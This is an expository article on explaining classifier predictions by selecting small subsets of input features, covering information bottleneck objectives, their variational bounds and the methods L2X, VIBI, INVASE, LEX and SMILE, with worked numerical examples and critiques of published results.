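# Explaining a classifier's predictions by small subsets of the input: information bottleneck methods and their limits

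## What does it mean to explain a prediction by a subset of its inputs?

A classifier is a trained model that turns an input, such as a photograph, a laser scan of a street or a recording of a heartbeat, into a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it assigned a particular input to a particular class. Explanation methods try to provide that reason. Some do so by selecting a small part of the input, such as a few points of the scan or a short stretch of the recording, that is meant to be enough to account for the output. Many of these methods use an objective from information theory called the information bottleneck, which is to keep as little of the input as possible while keeping what determines the output.

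### One heartbeat, explained twice

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a classifier that detects premature ventricular beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Each input is one beat, recorded as 288 consecutive voltage readings. Cardiologists divide such a trace into the small P wave, the tall spike of the QRS complex, the T wave, and the flat background between them.

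Menadjiev and colleagues explain a prediction by scoring stretches of the trace. In one typical premature beat, the QRS complex gets the highest score, +5.70. The unit is log-odds, the logarithm of a class's probability divided by the probability of its absence, so a contribution of 5.70 multiplies the odds of "premature" by about 300. To compare the beat with normal ones, the method replaces parts of the trace with generated stretches whose characteristics it draws from normal recordings, then measures how much the log-odds change. It also divides each stretch's total among its individual readings, so all 288 readings get a score. The highest is at reading 110, inside the QRS.

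A subset explanation of the same beat might be just "readings 98 to 122" (bounds invented here for illustration), with no scores or ranking. It makes a claim that anyone with access to the classifier can test by giving it those 25 readings without the other 263 and seeing whether it still returns "premature".

Some methods produce lists of this kind with conditions attached. In *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025) convert the scores of standard methods into rules of the form "if the reading at this time lies between these two values, then this class". Each rule has a confidence, which measures how reliably it goes with the class, and a coverage, which measures how many inputs it applies to. For 3D scans, the list contains points instead of times. *InfoCons* (2025) describes a method that selects a "critical subset" of a scan's points.

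### Features, masks and scores

A feature is one unit of the input that a method can keep or remove. It may be a pixel in a photograph or a point in a laser scan. *TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents a recording as a grid with one row per moment and one column per sensor, and each cell is a feature. A recording of 400 moments from three electrodes therefore has 1,200 features. Menadjiev and colleagues object that a single reading means nothing to a cardiologist, so they instead use nine stretches of the premature beat as features, made up of the three waves and six pieces of background.

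A mask is a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per feature, that marks which features stay, so each mask corresponds to one subset. Liu and colleagues multiply each reading by its entry in the mask, so a one leaves the reading unchanged and a zero sets it to zero. (Zero volts is a possible reading, so what should replace a removed feature is a separate problem.) A beat of 288 readings has 2²⁸⁸ masks, a number with 87 digits, and even if an explanation may contain only five readings there are about 16 billion candidates, too many to try for every prediction. This is one reason for soft masks, whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1. Gradient-based training can adjust such values gradually, which it can't do with entries that must be either 0 or 1. In Liu and colleagues' method, a network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each reading, which is the probability that the reading's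 entry in the final mask is a one.

An attribution score is a number that a method gives a feature to indicate its importance to one prediction. The score can be negative if the feature counted against the class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the large group of methods whose scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the input and its output on some reference input. It uses a small example to show how strongly the scores can depend on the reference. The model multiplies two numbers, and the input is (1, 1). A standard method called Integrated Gradients gives different answers for two references, and neither answer is a mistake. It gives each number half the credit when the reference is (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second number when the reference is (1, 0), because the first number is then the same in the reference and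 the input.

The disagreement between scoring methods is large on real recordings. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, applied 12 methods to networks that recognise nine kinds of heart finding and correlated the resulting score maps. Some closely related methods produced nearly identical maps, with a correlation of 0.96 for one pair, but correlations between methods built on different principles were uniformly low. A low correlation doesn't show which of two maps is wrong, or that either is, but it does mean that a user who sees only one map should ask which method produced it.

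Scores can be turned into a subset by setting a threshold, for instance by keeping the ten highest. Subsets are just a summary of scores, however, only if a single ranking of the features yields the best subset of every size. A made-up classifier with three features, each 0 or 1, shows how this can fail. It gives class A a probability of 0.9 if the first two features are both 1, 0.6 if they are not but the third is 1, and 0.1 in all other cases. The input is (1, 1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to 0. If only one feature is kept, the third is the best choice, since it keeps the probability at 0.6, while either of the others alone would let it fall to 0.1. If two are kept, the best pair is the first and second, which restore the full 0.9, so no ranking of the three features gives both the best single feature and the best pair.

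Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) state in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that a single ranking of features gives the best subset at every size if the best subset of each size contains the best subset of the next smaller size. This condition fails when features are useful only in combination. Møller and colleagues therefore distinguish methods that rank every feature from methods that look for a minimal set.

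### One prediction or a whole data set

Long before anyone tried to explain neural networks, statisticians used feature selection to find measurements that are useful across an entire data set, often so they could drop the rest and build a simpler model. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "instancewise feature selection" for explaining predictions with a subset that may differ from one input to the next.

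The heart recordings suggest why the subset has to be chosen separately for each input. Menadjiev and colleagues scored 40 premature beats, and the QRS complex had the highest total in 31 of them. Another part of the trace scored highest in the other nine, so one fixed list for the whole data set would misdescribe roughly a quarter of the predictions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) discusses a stricter version of the fixed list, a subset that must be enough for every conceivable input at once. It notes that such subsets often include nearly all features and therefore explain little.

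The method of Chen and colleagues combines global training with local explanations, which can confuse a newcomer. They train a single network on many inputs, and that network then picks a separate subset for each input.

Liu and colleagues ask for a subset that accounts for the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the classifier mistakes a loose electrode for a premature beat, a good explanation points to the artefact the electrode left in the trace. A cardiologist would be wrong to read this as a statement about the heart, because it explains only the classifier's output.

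### Enough to keep the prediction, enough to change it

A subset of the input features is sufficient if the classifier makes the same prediction when the other features are removed. A subset is contrastive if removing or altering its features changes the prediction.

"Preserves the prediction" can mean that the most probable class stays the same or, more strictly, that the class probabilities stay close to their original values. In the three-feature example, the third feature alone still makes class A the most probable, but its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The first two features together keep it at 0.9. Bassan and colleagues consider only the most probable class. Chen and colleagues train against the classifier's full set of class probabilities, so they count the drop to 0.6 as a loss.

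"Small" is ambiguous too. Bassan and colleagues distinguish a subset that is the smallest of all sufficient subsets from one that merely contains nothing superfluous. On the looser reading of "sufficient", the third feature alone is sufficient for class A, and no smaller subset is. The first two features together also contain nothing superfluous, since neither is sufficient without the other, but this subset is twice as large. A method that starts from the full input and removes features one at a time until it can remove no more may well stop at this pair.

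### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory offers a way to put a number on how much a subset has to do with the output. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a variable takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit (natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats). A fair yes-or-no label, with both values equally likely, has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A label that is "yes" nine times in ten has less, because a guess of "yes" is usually right: 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂(10/9) comes to about 0.47 bits.

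Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a feature copies the fair label but is wrong 10% of the time. Without the feature, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Once the feature is known, one value of the label has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The feature therefore carries 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, which is only a little over half of the information in the label, even though the feature is right 90% of the time.

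The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. In the example, seeing the feature changes the probabilities of the label from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). The divergence of the second pair from the first is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, again about 0.53 bits. The results match because mutual information is the average of this divergence over all values of the feature. Exchanging the two pairs gives a divergence of about 0.74 bits, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense.

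The information that a set of features carries about the label is not generally the sum of what each feature carries alone. Suppose one feature is a copy of the label with 10% errors, which carries about 0.53 bits. An exact duplicate of that feature adds nothing, and a second copy of the label with its own, independent 10% errors adds only about 0.21 bits. Features can also carry more information together than separately. If the label is "yes" exactly when two fair coins disagree, each coin alone carries zero bits about the label, but the two together carry one full bit. Neighbouring readings in a heart trace are close to duplicates, so the ten individually most informative readings may be a poor choice of ten.

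The explanation methods use the classifier's output in place of the label. Chen and colleagues look for the selection rule whose chosen features have the highest mutual information with that output. Because mutual information is an average over a population of inputs, it can't be computed from a single recording. Any method that uses it to explain a single prediction must first learn from many other recordings.

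### Where the methods come from

Explaining a prediction by a subset of its inputs draws on four lines of work. The oldest, the information bottleneck, was not developed to explain classifiers. Liu and colleagues trace it to Tishby and colleagues, who in 1999 posed the general problem of compressing a description of one variable while keeping its information about another.

Mask optimisation began in image recognition. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) searched for a mask whose effect on the classifier's output would show which region of an image mattered. Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the idea to recordings in 2021 with Dynamask, which learns a soft mask over time. Such methods run a new search for every input. Instance-wise selection, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead trains a network beforehand, which then explains each input in a single pass. Its first experiments selected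 only four to ten features, according to Møller and colleagues.

Logicians and complexity theorists call a subset sufficient only if the class provably stays the same whatever values the remaining features take. Bassan and colleagues date this work, by Ignatiev, Barceló, Darwiche and others, to 2019 and 2020. Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the smallest such subset is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which means that the running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the problem in the worst cases. For neural networks the problem is harder still. Requiring certainty can also make the subsets very large. Later work, including that of Wäldchen and colleagues in 2021, therefore requires only that a subset preserve the class with at least some chosen probability while the other features vary at random.

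The bottleneck methods for sensor data are more recent. Liu and colleagues published theirs for recordings in 2024, and *InfoCons* applied the same objective to 3D scans in 2025. In 2026, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues) extended the 2024 method to also search for a change to the recording that would produce a different class. The method searches only for changes to the readings the mask has selected.

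## How does the information bottleneck score a subset?

The information bottleneck assigns a single number to a way of selecting features:

score = I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z).

X is the input, Y is the classifier's output, and Z is the masked input, which is X with the unselected features set to zero. I(Y;Z) is high when the selected features alone predict the classifier's output well. I(X;Z) is high when they reveal a lot about the input. The formula subtracts this term, so including features irrelevant to the output only lowers the score. The user picks the weight β (beta), which is a positive number. An empty subset scores zero. Like mutual information, the score applies to a selection rule across many inputs, not to one subset of one recording.

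*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses this objective to explain an already trained classifier. Papers differ in which term β multiplies. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), which selects sentences from a text, first puts β in front of I(Y;Z), so a larger β keeps more of the input. In its training loss, β multiplies the penalty, as it does above, so a larger β keeps less of the input. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) calls this a narrower bottleneck.

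### Two bounds that make the score computable

Nobody can calculate either quantity exactly for a heart recording or a laser scan. I(Y;Z) requires p(y|z), the true probability of each output given only the selected features, which is an average over every input that looks the same after masking. I(X;Z) requires p(z), the frequency of each masked input across the whole population. Paranjape and colleagues use a workaround from a 2016 paper by Alemi and colleagues, which replaces each unknown distribution with one that a computer can evaluate, so that the direction of the resulting error is known.

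The output term can be written as I(Y;Z) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)], where E is the average over inputs and masks. A second network, the predictor, receives only the selected features and produces its own estimate q(y|z). The difference between E[log p(y|z)] and E[log q(y|z)] is an average KL divergence, which is never negative, so

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

The classifier doesn't change during training, so H(Y) is constant. Maximising the right-hand side therefore means minimising −E[log q(y|z)], which is the cross-entropy loss used to train ordinary classifiers.

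How tight the bound is depends on the predictor. The earlier feature, which copies a fair label with 10% errors, carries about 0.53 bits about the label. If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to the label the feature indicates, when the true probability is 0.9, the bound is only 0.36 bits. A good subset can therefore score badly because the predictor hasn't yet learned to use it.

The input term is itself an average KL divergence, I(X;Z) = E[D(p(z|x)‖p(z))]. It measures how far the masked versions of one particular input lie from masked inputs in general. Putting a prior r(z) in place of the unknown p(z) gives

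I(X;Z) ≤ E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

The excess is exactly D(p(z)‖r(z)), by an identity that *Restricting the Flow* (2020) states, so a prior that fits poorly overcharges for information.

Together the two bounds give a loss that gradient descent can minimise:

−E[log q(y|z)] + β E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

H(Y) minus this loss is a lower bound on the true score, so a low loss guarantees a certain minimum score. But the better of two selection rules can still have the higher loss, because the gap between the bound and the true score can differ between rules.

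### Charging for the mask instead of its contents

The KL divergence has a simple formula if the method adds noise to the features, as *Restricting the Flow* does inside the network, because both distributions are then normal. For a mask of ones and zeros the calculation is less convenient. Suppose the selector keeps feature j with probability θ, and the prior keeps it with probability π. Paranjape and colleagues show that the charge for that feature splits into two parts:

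D(mask) − θ log p(x),

where x is the feature's value and

D(mask) = θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log[(1 − θ)/(1 − π)].

The part with log p(x) is a penalty for including a value, small for common values and large for rare ones. Paranjape and colleagues drop this part because it averages out to a constant if θ and log p(x) are uncorrelated. The average of θ must also equal π, which training encourages but doesn't enforce. A selector for premature heartbeats might well violate the assumption of no correlation, since the abnormal spikes it should keep are also rare values.

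The remaining penalty depends only on the mask. With π = 0.1, keeping a feature for certain adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and dropping it adds about 0.15 bits. These amounts are the same whether the feature is a coin flip or a voltage measured to six digits. Paranjape and colleagues also point out that a mask of all ones is independent of the input, although it lets the whole input through. They avoid this by fixing π below 0.5, so the choice of prior limits the subset's size.

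Bang and colleagues derive a mask penalty differently. They show that I(X;Z) is at most I(X;M) plus a constant, where M is the mask, and then leave the constant out of the optimisation. But a constant as large as the input's entropy would make the inequality true for every mask, because part of the input can't carry more information than the whole. The inequality is therefore little help in deciding which of two subsets carries less information.

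The substitution is clearest in a method that selects training examples instead of features. *ASSS* (Lyu, Bao and Yan, 2026) approximates the information term with a count, the expected fraction of examples kept.

Liu and colleagues explicitly replace I(X;Z) with a penalty on the number of selected readings plus a penalty on the entropy of the mask, which pushes each probability θ towards 0 or 1. They then rewrite the sum as the KL divergence D(mask). The two are not equivalent, because the KL divergence subtracts the mask's entropy, so minimising it favours values of θ away from 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues keep the same KL divergence in their 2026 version and say it is meant to make the mask sparse and deterministic. Their default prior probability for finding important readings is 0.5. With that prior, the penalty is one bit whether a reading is always kept or always dropped, and it is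 lowest when θ is 0.5. Any pressure towards a small subset therefore has to come from another part of the training.

### Few bits are not few features

Even when calculated exactly, I(X;Z) does not measure the number of features selected. Suppose that two parts of an input each determine a fair yes-or-no output. One part is a single feature with 16 equally likely values, and the output is "yes" for the upper eight. The other is a pair of independent, fair binary features, and the output is "yes" exactly when they differ. Either part supplies the full 1 bit about the output. If the choice of features is fixed, I(X;Z) is the entropy of the selected features, which is 4 bits for the single feature and 2 bits for the pair. At β = 0.1, the single feature scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the pair scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the objective gives the two-feature subset the higher score.

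The mask penalty reverses the order. With a prior that keeps each of the three features with probability 0.1, the penalty is about 3.6 bits for selecting the single feature and about 6.8 for selecting the pair, so the scores become 0.64 and 0.32. A method that derives its loss from the bottleneck and then adds a mask penalty can therefore choose the subset that the bottleneck would have rejected.

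Exact duplicates also add features without adding bits, so ten copies of a selected feature score the same as one. Bang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the information term removes redundancy. In their example, a film review repeats the word "great", and they prefer the explanation "great, thought-provoking" to "great, great" because, they say, the repeated word shares more information with the review. By the definition of mutual information, "great, great" shares less. Their explanations are short because the method also fixes the number of words it selects.

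Liu and colleagues regard the preference for low-entropy features as a defect. In their example, every reading before time n is a coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. The reading at time n is the sum of those flips and one more, plus some random noise, and the output is "yes" when this reading exceeds n/2. The reading at time n is the obvious explanation because it determines the output by itself. But it is continuous, so it carries infinite information, and its penalty is infinite for any positive β. The earlier flips therefore score better, even though there are many of them and they predict the output imperfectly. If β is large, selecting nothing scores better still. Real instruments store a finite number of digits, so the infinity comes from the idealisation, but a precise reading can still have a larger penalty than several crude ones.

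### SMILE: a size limit and an information penalty together

In *SMILE*, Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026) want the preference that Liu and colleagues want to remove. SMILE makes medical diagnoses from several kinds of data at once, such as a CT scan and blood values. Its selector and classifier train together, so it doesn't explain a finished classifier. The classifier receives only the selected features, and Y is the patient's recorded diagnosis.

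The objective subtracts two penalties, β times I(X;Z) and λ times the number of selected features. In practice a hard limit of k features replaces the λ penalty. For breast cancer, k is 30 for each of three kinds of molecular data. Yang and colleagues explain the need for both penalties with an example of four features. The pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) each separate two classes of patients and are about equally informative about the class, so a size limit can't distinguish them. The information penalty favours (x₃, x₄), which has the lower entropy.

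They argue for low entropy partly on grounds of accuracy. In their bound, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data grows roughly with the square root of the information retained, divided by the number of training examples. This is a reason to build a classifier on (x₃, x₄), but not to think that an existing classifier used them. If a hospital's classifier had relied on (x₁, x₂), an explanation chosen for its low entropy would identify the wrong pair. The entropy of continuous measurements also depends on their units, so recording x₃ and x₄ on a finer scale could change which pair is chosen.

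Yang and colleagues estimate I(X;Z) by comparing patients' data after an encoder network has compressed it. They assume that the encoder loses no information, an assumption they themselves call over-optimistic. For breast cancer, one encoder turns 1,000 gene-expression values into 500 numbers.

SMILE's diagnostic results are good. It raised accuracy in predicting severe COVID-19 from 83.3%, for the best earlier system in the comparison, to 92.4%. In detecting depression from brain scans it reached 67.4% against 63.6% for the next best, although two other systems ranked patients better, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. To test the selector, Yang and colleagues replaced its choices with random masks for every kind of data:

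| Task | SMILE | Random masks |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype (accuracy, %) | 87.3 | 70.7 |
| Alzheimer's disease (accuracy, %) | 85.1 | 67.1 |
| COVID-19 severity (accuracy, %) | 92.4 | 80.3 |
| Depression (accuracy, %) | 67.4 | 63.9 |
| Glaucoma grade (Cohen's kappa, %) | 72.4 | 67.1 |

Learned selection clearly beats random selection here, though by only 3.5 points for depression. The other half of the ablation removes whole kinds of data, such as the CT scans. Neither variant sets β to zero while keeping the limit of k features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the information penalty contributed anything. Yang and colleagues note that with β = 0 their objective reduces to that of INVASE, a selection method from 2019, so a comparison with that setting would have tested their main claim.

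SMILE's selections preserved the classifier's prediction better than those of LIME and SHAP, two standard scoring methods. When only the selected patches of a COVID-19 scan remained, the probability of the predicted class fell by 30.2% for SMILE, 36.4% for LIME and 48.1% for SHAP. But LIME and SHAP were applied to a different network, one without a built-in selector. SMILE's network had been trained on masked scans, which may account for some of its advantage.

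### What beta sets

β works as an exchange rate. One more bit about the input is worth keeping only if it brings more than β bits about the output. The table below adds the feature that copies the output with 10% errors to the earlier example and gives the score of each choice at three values of β.

| Selected | Bits about output | Bits about input | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
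| The 16-valued feature | 1 | 4 | 0.60 | −1.00 | −1.40 |
| The binary pair | 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| The copy with errors | 0.53 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As β rises, the best choice changes from the pair to the imperfect copy and then to the empty subset. The 16-valued feature is not the best choice for any positive β, so you can't find the smallest sufficient subset by adjusting β.

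The selected features come from the input, so they can't carry more information about the output than about the input. So under the exact objective, no subset can score above zero once β reaches 1. Paranjape and colleagues still get useful selections with β fixed at 1 in all their experiments. This works because their mask penalty is a different quantity that is zero whenever the selector keeps each sentence with the prior's probability.

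Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, treat the whole series of models from a sweep over β as the result, rather than choosing one. They train a new model in which every feature passes through its own noisy channel, and they raise β steadily from near zero during a single training run. The model starts with all the information in the input and ends with predictions that ignore the input. In between, it passes through a series of approximations, each using less information than the one before. The order in which it stops using features shows how much its predictions depend on them.

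Nothing in the data or the classifier determines how many bits of input one bit of output is worth. A doctor checking a single diagnosis may accept a long explanation if it matches the output closely, while an engineer scanning thousands of errors may prefer a short, rough one. A value of β also doesn't carry over from one problem to the next. Yang and colleagues use values from 0.001 to 0.1, depending on the data set, and *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020) treats β as a setting to tune, regardless of its origin in the theory. Bang and colleagues tried seven values from 0 to 100 and kept the one whose predictor best reproduced the classifier's output on held-out data. That criterion doesn't measure how much of the input the explanation reveals.

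## How does a network learn to pick a subset?

Each training step of a neural network computes the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, and then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Choosing features doesn't fit this procedure. Suppose a selector gives four features the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0 and keeps the two with the highest scores. Raising the second score to 1.01 leaves the choice unchanged, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The loss changes only when the score of an unselected feature overtakes that of a selected one, and the change is abrupt.

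Comparing all 2^d subsets of d features isn't practical either, and fixing the subset size still leaves too many. In the methods below, the selector draws subsets at random instead. The methods differ mainly in how they use the result of a draw to update the scores.

### L2X: random draws and a soft mask

L2X, introduced by Chen and colleagues in *Learning to Explain*, trains two networks together. The selector reads the whole input and gives each feature a score. The predictor learns to estimate the classifier's output from the selected features, with the rest set to zero. Its cross-entropy loss is the output term of the bottleneck objective. L2X does not penalize information about the input, because the user limits the subset by fixing its size, k. Training requires the classifier's outputs on unlabelled inputs, but not access to its parameters.

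During training the selector draws features at random and favours those with high scores. A softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them, which gives 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 for the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0. One way to draw with exactly these probabilities is to add a random number G = −log(−log u) to each score, with u uniform between 0 and 1, and take the feature with the largest total. This is Gumbel noise, named after a statistician. "Take the largest" still has no useful gradient, so L2X replaces it with a second softmax:

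cᵢ = exp[(sᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ] / Σ exp[(sⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ].

Here s is the score and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The noise comes from outside the network, so for any given noise, each cᵢ changes smoothly with the scores and gradients can pass through it. To select k features, L2X repeats the draw k times and gives each feature its largest value across the draws.

Suppose k = 2 and the noise is 0.09, 1.50, −0.19 and 0.67 in the first draw and 1.03, −0.48, 0.37 and −0.05 in the second. Feature 2 narrowly wins the first draw, and feature 1 easily wins the second.

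| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score plus noise, first draw | 2.09 | 2.50 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Score plus noise, second draw | 3.03 | 0.52 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Mask at τ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Mask at τ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Mask at τ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At τ = 0.1 the mask is nearly a list of ones and zeros, but changing the scores barely changes it unless two totals are almost tied. At τ = 1 the mask responds well to the scores, but it passes a little of every feature to the predictor. Chen and colleagues use τ = 0.1 throughout.

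Both draws can pick the same feature. With these scores it happens about 44% of the time, and the mask then contains one feature instead of two. So k is only an upper limit during training. After training, L2X adds no noise and takes the k features with the highest scores. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a selector that avoids repeats by picking one feature at a time and setting the probabilities of features it has already picked to zero. The selector also outputs a probability of stopping at each step, so the number of features can vary between inputs.

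### What VIBI adds

VIBI, the bottleneck method of Bang and colleagues, uses L2X's two networks, sampling method and fixed k, and adds the mask penalty, weighted by β. When β = 0, VIBI is the same as L2X. Because k is fixed, the penalty can only change how the selector spreads its probabilities over the features.

Bang and colleagues checked the soft masks by measuring how often the predictor's class agreed with the classifier's, first when the predictor received the soft mask and then when it received a hard mask that kept the top k features intact and set everything else to zero. They used MNIST images of handwritten digits and IMDB film reviews that a classifier labels positive or negative.

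| Selected | L2X, soft (%) | L2X, hard (%) | VIBI, soft (%) | VIBI, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: 4 patches of 4×4 pixels | 95.3 | 65.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| Digits: 6 patches | 95.7 | 51.1 | 95.6 | 70.1 |
| Digits: 10 patches | 96.5 | 83.5 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Reviews: 1 sentence | 87.6 | 72.7 | 87.7 | 73.1 |
| Reviews: 5 words | 73.8 | 63.8 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| Reviews: 3 chunks of 5 words | 83.3 | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.0 |

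The drop is large. A mask value of 0.01 leaves a pixel at 1% of its brightness, but a network can learn to multiply by 100, so a predictor given the softly masked input may be using patches that the explanation leaves out. Agreement under a soft mask is therefore weak evidence about the chosen subset. The problem should be worse at high temperatures. Bang and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.7 for VIBI.

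With hard masks, VIBI beats L2X by 10 to 19 points on these digit settings. On the reviews, it gains at most two points in two settings and loses 3.4 points in the third. Bang and colleagues conclude that the compression term helps information flow only through the selected features. That is plausible for the digits, but they trained each method three times and reported only the best run. Their confidence intervals of about one point don't account for variation between runs. L2X did worse with six patches than with four, which suggests that this variation may be large.

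### INVASE: hard masks and a price per feature

A fixed k gives every explanation the same size, even if one prediction depends on two features and another on eight. With k = 5, the first explanation includes three features it doesn't need and the second leaves out three that it does. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes both L2X and VIBI as sensitive to the choice of k. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the size vary from input to input. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of being kept and decides each one with a separate weighted coin flip. The loss includes a penalty λ for each feature kept, so a feature is worth keeping only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than λ. The user must choose λ instead of k, and *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau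 and colleagues, 2023) reports that a good value is hard to find in practice.

The coin flips produce a hard mask, and as *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) explains, no gradient can pass back through it from the predictor to the selector. INVASE instead uses the policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that needs only the loss for each mask the selector drew. The update makes high-loss masks less probable, in proportion to their loss. A third network, the baseline, predicts from all the features, and INVASE subtracts its loss from the predictor's to reduce noise.

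In a made-up case with λ = 0.05, a mask with two features gives a predictor loss of 0.40 on one input, for a total loss of 0.40 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.50. A mask with one feature gives a predictor loss of 0.35 on the same input, for a total of 0.40. Because these totals are close, the updates push down the probability of both masks about equally hard. If the baseline's loss is 0.30, subtracting it leaves 0.20 and 0.10, so the update now pushes the first mask down twice as hard as the second. The baseline's loss doesn't depend on the mask, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and mainly makes individual updates less erratic.

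However, each loss value applies to a whole mask. A useless feature that appears beside a good one gets the same credit, and telling the two apart takes many sampled masks. Chen and colleagues chose Gumbel noise partly because its gradients vary less in practice than those from this kind of method. INVASE trains its predictor on the same kind of hard mask that the user will see, so it avoids the drop in the table above.

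INVASE also differs in what it explains. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that INVASE's predictor learns from the true labels, not from an existing classifier's outputs, and therefore treats the predictor as the model that INVASE explains. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) describes INVASE's purpose as reducing overfitting in predictive models. Using INVASE to explain an existing classifier requires replacing the labels with that classifier's outputs.

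### LEX: one likelihood, different parts

L2X started from mutual information and INVASE from a KL divergence, yet Senetaire and colleagues show that they optimise nearly the same thing. Their framework, LEX (for "latent variable as explanation"), treats the mask as an unobserved random variable in an ordinary statistical model. The selector draws a mask, some rule fills in the removed features, and the predictor assigns probabilities to the classes. The likelihood of an output y is its average probability over all these random steps:

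log E[q(y|filled-in input)] − λE[R(mask)],

where q is the predictor's probability for y and R is a penalty that grows with the subset. L2X and INVASE put the logarithm inside the average instead of outside, which can never give a larger value, so each maximises a lower bound on this likelihood. So does REAL-X, a 2021 method that trains its predictor on random masks to stop the selector from signalling the answer through its choice. A 2016 method by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola that selects passages from texts fits the same scheme.

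| Method | How it draws the mask | What limits the size | What replaces removed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | k Gumbel draws | k | Zeros |
| INVASE | A coin flip per feature | A penalty per feature | Zeros |
| REAL-X | A coin flip per feature | A penalty per feature | Zeros |
| Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola | A coin flip per word | A penalty per word and per break between passages | Padding, or nothing |

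VIBI isn't among the methods they derive. It has the same output term as L2X, but its penalty compares the selector's probabilities with a prior, so the penalty isn't a function of the drawn mask alone.

Taking the logarithm before or after averaging over masks affects what the selector learns. Suppose the selector is equally likely to draw a mask that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, and its natural logarithm is −0.69. The average of the two logarithms is −1.20. Training on the bound therefore penalises a selector that spreads its probability over good and bad masks, and pushes it towards one subset per input. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible selector under their objective always picks a single subset for each input, apart from ties. Senetaire and colleagues instead use a tighter bound, which averages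 over ten masks before taking the logarithm.

The shared likelihood doesn't favour small subsets, so only the penalty or k makes the selector choose few features. Without a limit on size, the selector can keep every feature, and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. Senetaire and colleagues note that training sometimes leaves out features anyway, by accident, for instance because of how the networks were initialised.

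They also separate two ways of explaining a trained classifier. The classifier can serve as the predictor, or a new network can learn to imitate it from masked inputs, as in L2X and VIBI. With a new network, the selector learns which features are enough for that network to imitate the classifier. The original classifier may respond quite differently to an input full of zeros, since such inputs did not appear in its training data.

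### One selector for all inputs, or a new search for each

Other methods don't train a selector and instead start afresh for every input. Fong and Vedaldi's method and Dynamask each search for a mask. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, and Kernel SHAP also queries the classifier on many altered copies.

The clearest advantage of a trained selector is that it needs little computation per explanation. L2X needs one pass through the selector, while LIME and Kernel SHAP need thousands of evaluations of the classifier. Chen and colleagues timed 10,000 explanations on one graphics card and found L2X much faster than both, even with its training time included. The advantage depends on how many predictions need explaining. Someone who wants to understand a single misdiagnosis would first have to collect suitable recordings and train two networks,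 and would have to retrain them after any update to the classifier.

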